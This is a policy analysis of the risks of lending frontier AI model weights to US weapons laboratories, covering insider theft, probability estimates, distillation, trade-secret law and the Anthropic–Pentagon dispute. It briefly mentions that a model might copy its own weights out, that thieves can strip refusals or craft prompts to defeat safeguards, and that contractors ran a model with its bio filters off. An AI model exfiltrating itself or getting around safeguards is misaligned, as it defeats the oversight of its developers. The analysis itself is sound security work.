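A laboratory would not be the first outside organisation to hold a closed model. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold access to Claude, and Amazon and Google ran it in their own data centres. OpenAI's published list of suppliers in July 2025 showed ChatGPT running on computers from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and the company signed a large computing deal with Amazon that November. Google runs its Gemini models mainly on its own machines, but it also sells a version that customers can install in their own data centres, even on air-gapped networks.

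On those figures, two or three cloud companies host Claude, and probably four or five have hosted OpenAI's models, besides the copy of o3 at Los Alamos. The count is approximate because a company that sells a model may forward requests to the developer's servers, and a company that rents out computers may never have received the newest weights. The count also understates the number of places to attack, since one cloud company can run the same model in many buildings.

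*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. According to the post, Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage, including by teams at its hosting companies, and probably could not. Some of those companies build rival models. The disagreement depends partly on whom the ASL-3 standard counts as a sophisticated insider. Covering a host's technicians, who can touch the machines but aren't authorised to read the weights, would address a real danger. But if the standard excludes the host's senior engineers and executives because they have authorised access, it leaves out people with a strong motive to copy a competitor's model.

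A cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk losing much of its business. That risk strongly deters the company, but not an employee who is working for someone else.

### Thefts and break-ins

The clearest proven theft by an insider at an AI company took place at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the indictment, Ding spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China.

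Ding's method resembles Wen Ho Lee's at Los Alamos, because both men changed how files looked to the systems meant to guard them. Thiergart wrote that Ding took more than 500 documents and called the chip designs classified, but the designs were a company's trade secrets. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a model's weights, and copying weights through a notes application would not have worked.

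Other companies have accused departing staff of theft without proving it in court. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential files before leaving for OpenAI.

On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). If the accusation is true, the target was probably executives' conversations. Limits on outgoing data would not stop know-how from leaking through speech. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's levels from weights to research know-how, point out that a brief conversation can give some of it away.

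The same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral announced that their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

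The intrusion shows that attackers can quickly get into one of the best-funded AI companies through a supplier. It is weak evidence about the security of the weights, because a competent company keeps them well away from its salary records. The nearest government equivalent is the 2025 SharePoint attack on NNSA, in which hackers also got in through purchased software.

In an earlier incident at Anthropic, a few contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw to obtain an API key and ran models they were not supposed to use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could have used Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological information. Anthropic learned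 of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors had access only to the models' outputs, and nobody took any weights.

None of these incidents is known to have exposed a closed model's weights, but RAND warns that the most capable attackers often go unnoticed for years. CSIS reports that OpenAI has disclosed breaches of its internal systems by intruders seeking sensitive details of its model designs.

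### How the two kinds of institution compare

The table compares a weapons laboratory's classified network with a leading developer. An ordinary research system at an Office of Science laboratory would do much worse than the classified network.

| | Weapons laboratory, classified network | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Government clearances | Private checks, on a workforce with many foreign citizens |
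| Physical protection | Armed guards, restricted areas, bans on personal devices in the strictest rooms | Guarded data centres, many of them run by other companies |
| Network isolation | No connection to the internet | At the prototype stage at Anthropic |
| Monitoring of insiders | Incomplete in 2023; new rules since, with isolated sites monitoring themselves | Anthropic aims to have central records of critical AI development by January 2027 |
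| Staff turnover | Many long careers | Strong competition for the same engineers |
| Speed of repair | Some known faults left for six years or more | Hours for one urgent fault, months for larger changes |

Isolation is the laboratories' greatest advantage, and a developer can't copy it for a model it sells to the public. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights. A laboratory that used a model only for its own research would not have to connect it to the internet.

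But isolation alone doesn't put the laboratories high on RAND's scale. A complete air gap is an SL5 measure and an insider threat program is an SL3 measure, but the levels are cumulative, so a laboratory with an air gap and only a partial insider threat program would fall short of SL3. The companies have modern software and large security teams, but they lack the physical isolation and background checks that matter most against a foreign state. For a model that only a few hundred cleared people used, the laboratory's shortfall looks easier to fix, since monitoring one new machine properly is a much smaller job than monitoring all of DOE's classified networks.

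Staff turnover is harder to judge, because the companies don't publish how long people with access to weights stay. Thiergart argued that government clearances were too slow for AI companies and that the strict separation of teams common in secret work would slow research too much. The companies therefore compete partly by hiring quickly, which leaves them less time to get to know the people they trust. Departing engineers also take know-how to their next employer. People at a weapons laboratory often stay for decades, so their colleagues are more likely to notice a change in behaviour, although long service did not stop Lee.

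The companies seem to fix things faster. Anthropic closed the contractors' route the day it heard about it, whereas GAO reported in 2023 that DOE had left most of the insider-threat problems on one list unresolved for six years. That comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, because closing one route is much easier than reforming a department's whole program. Anthropic's trial of isolated networks, a job closer to that kind of reform, slipped by four and a half months, which is still a short delay by DOE's standards.

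A company can loosen its rules just as quickly. Anthropic narrowed its security standard by amending a footnote, and no outsider had to approve the change. DOE's orders take years to change, and Congress's auditors check and publicly report what the department has done about their findings. A developer that claims its own servers are safer has no comparable outside auditor to cite.

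## How much does each additional holder raise the risk of theft?

When a developer gives a laboratory a copy of its weights, the developer keeps its own copy, and so do the cloud companies that host the model. A thief needs only one copy, so the laboratory's adds to the risk of theft even if the laboratory guards it better than anyone else. How much harm it adds depends on the laboratory's security, how attackers choose their targets, and how long a stolen model stays valuable.

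### A first calculation

Suppose that each holder has some chance of losing the weights to a thief in a given year: p₁ for the first holder, p₂ for the second, and so on up to pₙ. Suppose also that the thefts are independent, so that a theft from one holder makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely. The chance that nobody loses the weights is then the product of each holder's chance of keeping them, and the chance of at least one theft is

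1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A new holder raises this by its own p times the chance that nobody else has lost the weights that year.

Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and a 2% chance of stealing them from each of three cloud hosts. The chance of no theft is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.894, so the chance of a theft is about 10.6%. Adding a laboratory with a 1% annual chance of theft raises that by 0.01 × 0.894, or about 0.9 percentage points. A laboratory with a 5% chance adds about 4.5 points. If the 1% laboratory holds the weights for only 90 days, it adds about 0.2 points.

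An additional holder can add meaningful risk even when the weights are already in many places. In this example, the other holders reduce the laboratory's contribution by only about a tenth. The laboratory also adds proportionally more risk as the other holders improve their security. If the developer and its hosts each got their risk down to 1%, the chance of a theft without the laboratory would be 3.9%, and a laboratory at 1% would raise it by about a quarter, compared with about a twelfth in the example.

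### Published estimates

The percentages in the example are invented because the published estimates are too weak to use instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this doesn't rule out a substantial risk. Five leading developers over four years make 20 company-years without a known theft, and that record would still occur about one time in 20 if each company had a 14% risk of theft each year. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed.

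*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, counts a holder as secure against a class of attackers if it has a 95% chance of defeating their attempt to steal the weights in under two months. A holder that barely met this standard and faced six such attempts in a year would have about a 26% chance of losing the weights. So a 5% annual risk of theft is not obviously too high an estimate for a developer under attack by capable states.

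Dean also reports a strong consensus among people polled at AI security workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry more about theft than other specialists do, though they also know more about it. In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, but a single scenario is not an estimate of how likely that theft is.

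Prediction markets add almost no evidence. The play-money market *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* implied a 50% chance of this before 2030, but traders had staked only about 100 units, too little to make the estimate informative.

### Holders that share suppliers

Thefts from different holders aren't independent, because holders buy many of the same chips and software. If each holder's own risk stays the same, this overlap reduces the risk that an extra holder adds. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% risk of theft, and half of that risk comes from a hidden flaw in equipment the developer also uses. If a thief who exploited the flaw would steal the weights from both, the developer would have lost them even without the laboratory, so the laboratory adds only about half a percentage point to the total risk.

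The laboratory can raise the overall risk of theft by at most its own probability of theft, 1 percentage point, provided that its arrival doesn't make the other holders less safe. It would add the full point if thefts from it never coincided with thefts elsewhere, and nothing if they always did.

Shared suppliers create risks for several companies at once. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. The hackers didn't take any model's weights, but the stolen data was more than twice the size of Kimi K3's weights, which is a reason not to rely on large file sizes to prevent theft over a network.

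Attackers can also use a newly discovered software flaw against everyone who has not yet repaired it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A laboratory may install fixes later than a cloud company because staff must bring updates into an isolated network. But isolation also makes the flaw much harder to reach, so the delay probably matters more for the laboratory's ordinary systems.

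A new holder can make the others less safe if it connects to their systems. CSIS warns that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way to reach data held by companies without breaking into NNSA's own systems. It cites Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has used stolen API keys and compromised cloud accounts to access sensitive data. If laboratory researchers could log in to a developer's servers, a thief who stole a researcher's credentials might reach the developer's copy of the weights. A copy on an isolated laboratory machine creates no such route, so it is safer than a connection as far as this risk is concerned.

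### Attackers who choose their target

The first calculation treats thefts as accidents that strike each holder at random, but a thief would choose which holder to attack. Suppose that one attacker can make one serious attempt a year, knows every holder's defences, and goes after the weakest. If the percentages above are the attacker's chances of success, the attacker picks the developer and succeeds 5% of the time. Adding a laboratory where the chance of success is 1% doesn't change the risk, because the attacker still picks the developer, but adding one where it is 8% raises the risk to 8%, because the attacker switches to the laboratory.

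On this view, adding a laboratory doesn't raise the risk of theft as long as it is better defended than the weakest existing holder. This is the best theoretical argument for custody at a weapons laboratory, but it assumes that the attacker makes only one attempt, and the most capable states can make several. AI Frontiers describes an operation in which hackers attack a project's computers while other teams recruit its staff, tamper with its equipment and study its power use for clues about the model. An intelligence service with 1,000 people could do this to several holders at once, in which case the risks would add up almost as they did in the first calculation.

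Which holder is weakest also depends on the attacker. A criminal group working over the internet would probably target a company, but an intelligence service with a recruit inside a laboratory would find the laboratory easier to steal from, however well it was defended against others.

A weapons laboratory is more likely than a cloud company to employ someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service, because these services have wanted its secrets for decades and would keep trying to get them even if it held no AI model. A spy who got onto the classified network for warhead data might be able to take the weights as well, so an estimate of the laboratory's risk that considered only people who want AI models would be too low. Keeping the weights on a machine that weapons staff can't log in to would remove much of this added risk, but it would also prevent them from using the model.

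An attack on a weapons laboratory could do harm even if it failed. CSIS points out that the US government might mistake an attempt to steal commercial AI for spying on nuclear systems and retaliate much more strongly than it otherwise would. This could deter some thieves, but it also raises the danger of escalation if others try anyway. The first calculation leaves out that danger.

### Moving and backing up the file

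Each backup or unwiped delivery drive adds risk as another holder would, because a thief who gets it has the whole model. MIRI (2024) told the Commerce Department that weights tend to be more secure when they are stored in fewer places, because a defender can protect each place better and fewer people can share the file.

Each new model also has to be delivered, which adds a separate risk every time. If each delivery carried a 0.1% chance of theft, again purely for illustration, a laboratory that took four new models a year would add about 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk. That is nearly half of what the laboratory with a 1% chance of theft adds by storing the weights all year. Armed guards like those who escorted o3 to Los Alamos cost little relative to that risk.

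The risk from a loan also lasts until every copy has been destroyed. A forgotten backup can extend that risk from 90 days to years, although the model would lose value over that time. A laboratory would need a reliable inventory of copies, which can be hard to keep. Los Alamos once spent months establishing that two classified disks reported missing had never existed.

The two known leaks of leading models came through copies that developers had given to outsiders. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. After a Mistral model leaked in 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither recipient resembled a classified laboratory, and Meta had approved a large and scattered group of people. The leaks are therefore better evidence about casual sharing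 than about custody, but they do show that weights can leak from outside the developer.

### The NSA's lost hacking tools

Government custodians have lost copyable software too. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it.

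Others soon used the tool. In May 2017 attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which also spread in other ways. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

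The government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's hacking tools. The newest files in the first release dated from 2013, which suggests someone copied them about three years before the public learned of it. The FBI found that two NSA workers had taken classified material home. One, the contractor Harold Martin, had about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. The other, Nghia Pho, helped develop hacking tools. Both went to prison for keeping the material, but prosecutors charged neither with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

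The fifty terabytes Martin took is about 32 times the size of Kimi K3. He accumulated it over many years while working for one of the most secretive agencies in the government, where clearances and guarded buildings didn't stop him from carrying storage out of the door.

The NSA's hacking tools were harder to protect than weights in two ways. Operators had to send copies outside the agency to use them against other people's computers, while a model on an isolated laboratory machine never needs to leave it. The tools were also much smaller, and so easier to copy out. But Microsoft could limit the damage from EternalBlue by patching Windows, and no patch can stop stolen weights from working.

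AI Frontiers reports that the NSA began requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive actions after Edward Snowden, another contractor, gave its files to journalists in 2013. The Shadow Brokers' tools may have left the NSA before that change, so their leak doesn't show that the rule fails. But Martin and Pho both kept taking material home after 2013, which suggests that the agency was slow to apply its new controls everywhere.

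### The number of people with access

The more people can read the raw weights, the more likely it is that a foreign power has recruited or coerced at least one of them. If each person has the same independent chance q of being compromised in this way, the chance that at least one of n people is compromised is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The result depends heavily on q, and estimates of q differ enormously.

Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the people with access at a leading American AI company were compromised, rising to 1% in 2026. The 0.5% roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important workers on the Manhattan Project. That share is about five people, so finding one or two more spies would change it considerably. Several of the Soviet Union's wartime sources spied out of political conviction, and a foreign government might find fewer such people today.

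The NSA's experience suggests a lower rate. Snowden, Martin and Pho are three people in a workforce of tens of thousands, or roughly one in 10,000, and Martin and Pho are not known to have worked for a foreign power. Prosecutions suggest an even lower rate of about one in a million a year, since the United States annually charges a handful of people with espionage out of several million who hold clearances. But that counts only spies who were caught and publicly charged.

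| People who can read the weights | Chance that at least one is compromised, if 0.5% are | If one in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 9.5% |

The estimates differ too much for the table to be used to calculate a laboratory's actual risk, but comparisons between its rows are more reliable. Cutting the number of readers from 100 to 20 reduces the chance of theft by a factor of four or five at either rate. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading developer could interact with the weights in their daily work. A laboratory that gave 20 administrators access would therefore face much less insider risk than the developer, but its risk would add to the developer's.

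A compromised person also has to get the weights out. Controls like those RAND recommends, which let people use the weights without reading them, would stop many insiders from doing so. For a well-run custodian, the table is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

The model might also copy itself out. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists this among possible thefts. MIRI warned in 2024 that future models might manage it, but doubted that models at the time could. An isolated laboratory network would be a good place to test a model suspected of trying, because it has no connection through which the model could send its weights.

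### What a thief would gain

A thief gains most from a model that nobody else can get. For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a public closed model had first reached the same score. Flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been ahead of the free alternatives for about two months, at least on that measure.

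Stolen closed weights probably keep their advantage over open-weight models longer for hacking than for general use, so a thief who wants a model for hacking gets more from the theft. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with its average estimate of four months for general ability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI judged the same model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

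The decline matters when a developer decides how long to lend a model. Suppose a stolen model has its full value on the day of release and loses value steadily until an open model matches it, after four months for general ability or seven for hacking. The table applies this assumption to the laboratory with a 1% yearly risk. The first column of figures gives the percentage points that the laboratory adds to the chance of theft. The other two weight each theft by the value the model has left when it is stolen.

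| When the laboratory holds the weights | Added chance of theft | Adjusted, if value lasts four months | Adjusted, if value lasts seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full year from release | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| The first 90 days | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 90 days, starting four months after release | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

Under the four-month assumption, returning the weights after 90 days removes hardly any of the expected harm, because most of it comes from thefts in the first weeks. Delaying the loan would remove nearly all of the harm, but researchers testing whether a new model is dangerous need the weights early, when they are most worth stealing. Researchers who only want to develop methods for studying models could wait.

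A stolen model keeps some value to a thief even after an open model matches its score. A thief with the exact weights can use them to find prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those prompts on the developer's own service for as long as customers rely on that model. The zero in the table is therefore too low, but the pattern should hold.

Unreleased models may be more valuable to steal than released ones. Banerjee argues, in a self-described hastily written list, that stolen weights aren't worth much to another state if open models are only a couple of months behind, but that a lagging country could catch up by using an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. That is hard to reconcile with Raschka's figures for released models, but it is conceivable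 for an unreleased model that could do much of a research team's work. A laboratory that tested models before release would therefore hold the weights most worth stealing.

For a released model, thieves have an easier source than the laboratory. They can distil the model by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers. Toner reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies that it believed were doing this. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that those exchanges totalled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and notes that distillation avoids every defence that companies have built around their weights. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published the paper, wants the government to act against the practice.

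Experts disagree about how much distillation helps. Toner thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese companies follow American ones so closely. In September 2026, however, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency wrote that such campaigns "form the core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The two views may not conflict, since a company can build its strategy around distillation without owing most of its progress to it. Nobody has measured the effect because, according to CNAS, that would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

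Distillation doesn't give a rival the model itself, as Toner stresses. It can shorten some stages of training, but the rival still needs its own model to train. It also works poorly for anything the original model refuses to answer, which may partly explain why open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. A thief with the weights can remove the refusals, so theft adds more for abilities that the developer's safeguards restrict than for those it sells without restriction.

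A thief who only wants to use a stolen model needs little equipment. AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3 on eight of its own chips. In November 2026, the cloud company Spheron charged $53.92 an hour, or about $1,300 a day, for an eight-chip server able to hold the model. Nobody outside the companies that built them knows how large the best closed models are, but a criminal group, let alone a state, could still afford to run one several times the size of Kimi K3.

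Thunder Compute reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3 as a commercial service, and using a stolen model to automate research would take far more. According to War on the Rocks, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China has 15%. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could profit by selling access to a stolen model, because it would lack the chips to compete with the developer on price. But a few servers would be enough for a small unit using the model to break into computers.

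## What would developers require before handing over weights?

No developer has published the terms on which it would give a national laboratory a copy of its weights. The agreement for the escorted delivery of o3 to Los Alamos is private, and OpenAI's later memorandum with DOE leaves the terms to separate agreements for each project. Outsiders can only infer developers' requirements from federal orders, the companies' promises, the law on secrets, and a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

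The closest thing to a public list of terms comes from the government. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give agencies access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that this access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, with the details left to negotiation. Participation is voluntary, so officials presumably listed what they expected developers to demand. But "access" could mean an account on the developer's servers, and a developer would want stricter terms for handing over a copy of the weights.

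### Security, keys and people

A developer would almost certainly insist on a named security standard, because a contract that required only "adequate" security would let the laboratory judge its own compliance. The June order also suggests a named standard, and Anthropic has publicly promised to protect its weights against a defined set of attackers. That promise would mean much less if a less well protected copy existed elsewhere.

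The developer would also want to check that the laboratory met the standard, and would need employees with clearances to do so. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer without that clearance might have to wait as long.

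It is less certain that developers would require control over copies and keys, because nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI kept any technical control over o3 after delivering it. A laboratory could store the encrypted weights on a machine that needs a key from a separate device each time it loads the model. The device would release the key only to software that both the laboratory and the developer had approved. On an air-gapped network, the device would have to be inside the laboratory, and a cleared employee of the developer could visit every month to renew the key. If the visits stopped, the key would expire and nobody could load the model again.

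This would let the developer enforce the end of a loan, but it would not protect the weights from someone who could read them while the model was running. A laboratory whose physicists relied on the model every day would probably refuse such an arrangement, since the developer could cut them off mid-project. Researchers who only wanted to study the model could tolerate an interruption.

The developer would probably also ask for a short list of named, cleared users. The June order's reference to insider risk supports this, as does OpenAI's use of its own cleared researchers at the NNSA laboratories. The right to approve the list would be harder to get, because a company could use it to keep out critics. The developer would also struggle to control where researchers work afterwards. California, where Lawrence Livermore is, generally voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor,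 so a developer would have to rely on researchers' promises not to reveal what they had learned.

Protecting developers from one another is a particular problem because the laboratories already work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. No developer has publicly demanded this protection, but Ropes & Gray advised AI companies that early government access carries competitive risks. A separate team and machine for each company's model could protect them, but would make the research worse, because a team that applies one method to several models can tell whether a finding is general or peculiar to one company. A reasonable compromise would let the same government researchers study several models but exclude anyone who consults for a developer or is on loan from one.

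Companies that lend confidential material to outside scientists commonly ask to review papers before publication, and an AI developer would very likely do the same. The developer has a good reason to remove details of a model's design, but it also has a motive to delay a paper showing that its model deceives people. The agreement could limit the review to trade secrets, set a deadline after which the researchers may publish, and let the government see every result whatever the review's outcome.

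### What the law on secrets covers

A company and a federal laboratory often work together under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The company can contribute money, staff, equipment or information, and the laboratory can contribute anything except money. Federal law forbids the government to disclose trade secrets that the company brings to the project, with no time limit. Information that the project produces gets weaker protection. The agency may withhold it for up to five years if it would have been a trade secret had the company supplied it.

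The original weights would therefore have lasting protection, while a map of the internal patterns that make the model refuse a request might be protected for only five years. That is long enough for a single model, because open-weight models catch up within months. The limit matters more for design know-how that a company reuses from one model to the next. The statute was not written with retrained models in mind, and a version that a laboratory had altered would be partly the company's secret and partly the project's result. A careful developer would have the agreement treat every altered version as the developer's confidential property.

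The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the act itself, though they can ask a court to stop an agency from disclosing their secrets unlawfully.

The act's more serious gap is that it is aimed at federal employees, while most of the people guarding weights at a laboratory would work for a contractor. The law against stealing trade secrets, under which a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, applies to contractors too, but it punishes only deliberate theft, not carelessness. A developer would therefore want confidentiality duties in a contract with the laboratory's operator as well as with DOE.

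The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, so a developer would want one in writing. The weights would easily qualify. Test reports written by government scientists have less protection, because the government did not obtain them from the company. The five-year CRADA protection can cover such reports, so developers have a good reason to prefer a CRADA.

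### If the government compels a developer to hand over the weights

A developer required to supply its weights under S. 2938 would have little power to set conditions, and the bill offers no compensation. The developer could still sue under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides in order to sell them. The law later allowed the agency to use such data when considering competitors' products and to publish some of it. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

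| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could later disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific | No, because Monsanto had no firm reason to expect secrecy |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Limited protection, with notice of how the agency could use and disclose the data | No, because Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell |

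Even where the government had taken its property, Monsanto could claim only money. It could not stop the disclosure.

S. 2938 contains no promise of confidentiality, so developers covered by it might be in a similar position to Monsanto before 1972. The government could also argue that they had accepted the duty in return for permission to deploy their models. That argument is weaker because the bill would fine a company that refused a request even if it never released the model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court also distinguished a permit to sell dangerous pesticides from the ordinary right to sell raisins, which the government may not treat as a benefit it grants in exchange for property. Judges would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like the pesticides or the raisins.

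The developer would have a harder case if DOE tested the weights and kept them secret, since Monsanto's complaint concerned disclosure and use for competitors' benefit. The case would be harder still if a spy stole the copy, because courts generally treat a loss through government carelessness as a matter for a negligence suit. The law that allows such suits against the United States excludes the acts of independent contractors and many policy decisions, though the developer might sue the contractor instead.

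A developer would probably want the agreement to include compensation for theft of the weights, although no company has said so publicly. DOE might find this condition the hardest to accept. With narrow exceptions, a federal agency cannot promise to cover an unlimited future loss unless Congress has authorised it. Congress has done so for nuclear accidents through the Price-Anderson Act, under which DOE indemnifies its contractors, but it has passed nothing similar for stolen models. The two sides could set a fixed sum instead, but they would have trouble agreeing on a model's value, which falls quickly after release.

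### When weights become classified

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. Weights that a company trained with its own money and keeps on its own servers don't normally meet that test, however dangerous the model is. A copy at Los Alamos might meet it, because officials could argue that the government controls the copy. A developer would want the agreement to state that custody alone does not make the weights classified.

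Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as Restricted Data even if a private person worked it out. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

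If NNSA's testers found that a closed model could work out a real design secret, the government might claim that the weights, including the copies that serve the developer's customers, contained Restricted Data. No court has considered such a claim, and a model that can derive an answer does not store it the way a document does. Still, a developer has reason to agree in advance on who would learn of such a finding and what the government could do about it.

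Retraining a model on classified data creates a more immediate problem. Anything that incorporates classified information has to carry the same classification. Training spreads the influence of each example across the model's weights, and nobody can reliably remove that influence or prove that no prompt would reveal the classified information. A cautious official would therefore classify the whole file at the level of the most highly classified data used in training. Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date, so the file might never leave the laboratory.

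The laboratory could avoid much of this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on file, a common way to adapt models. Only the add-on would then need to be classified, and the laboratory could delete it separately. Some research requires changing the full model, however, and for that a developer would probably insist that the laboratory use a separate copy and destroy it afterwards.

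Destroying an unaltered copy is also more realistic than returning it, because drives that have been in a classified machine cannot easily leave the site. The developer would probably want an inventory of the copies and a witness to their destruction.

Government negotiators might resist a fixed end date. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance on acquiring AI systems calls for rights to modify and upgrade them, possibly without the original developer. The Pentagon wants to avoid depending on one supplier for decades. Trope adds that standard federal procurement contracts can oblige a company to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. A developer under such a contract could not withdraw its model just because it thought the government had broken the terms. A CRADA is not a procurement contract, so a developer could more easily negotiate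 its own exit.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Of the conditions developers might require, limits on use have the best public evidence, because Anthropic insisted on them and the government retaliated. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

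In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

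At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The government did not carry out this second threat. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since they treated Claude as essential to national security and its maker as a danger to it.

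Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered the whole government to phase out its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, a ban that government lawyers later conceded had no statutory basis. The dispute also affected DOE, where NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders to the company, although Anthropic's dispute was with a different department.

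Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic feared what the military might do with a model that had no limits on its use. The government did not rebut evidence from Anthropic that the company could not monitor or shut down a deployed copy. The same evidence showed that the company's limits on use were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and might not have known if the Pentagon broke them.

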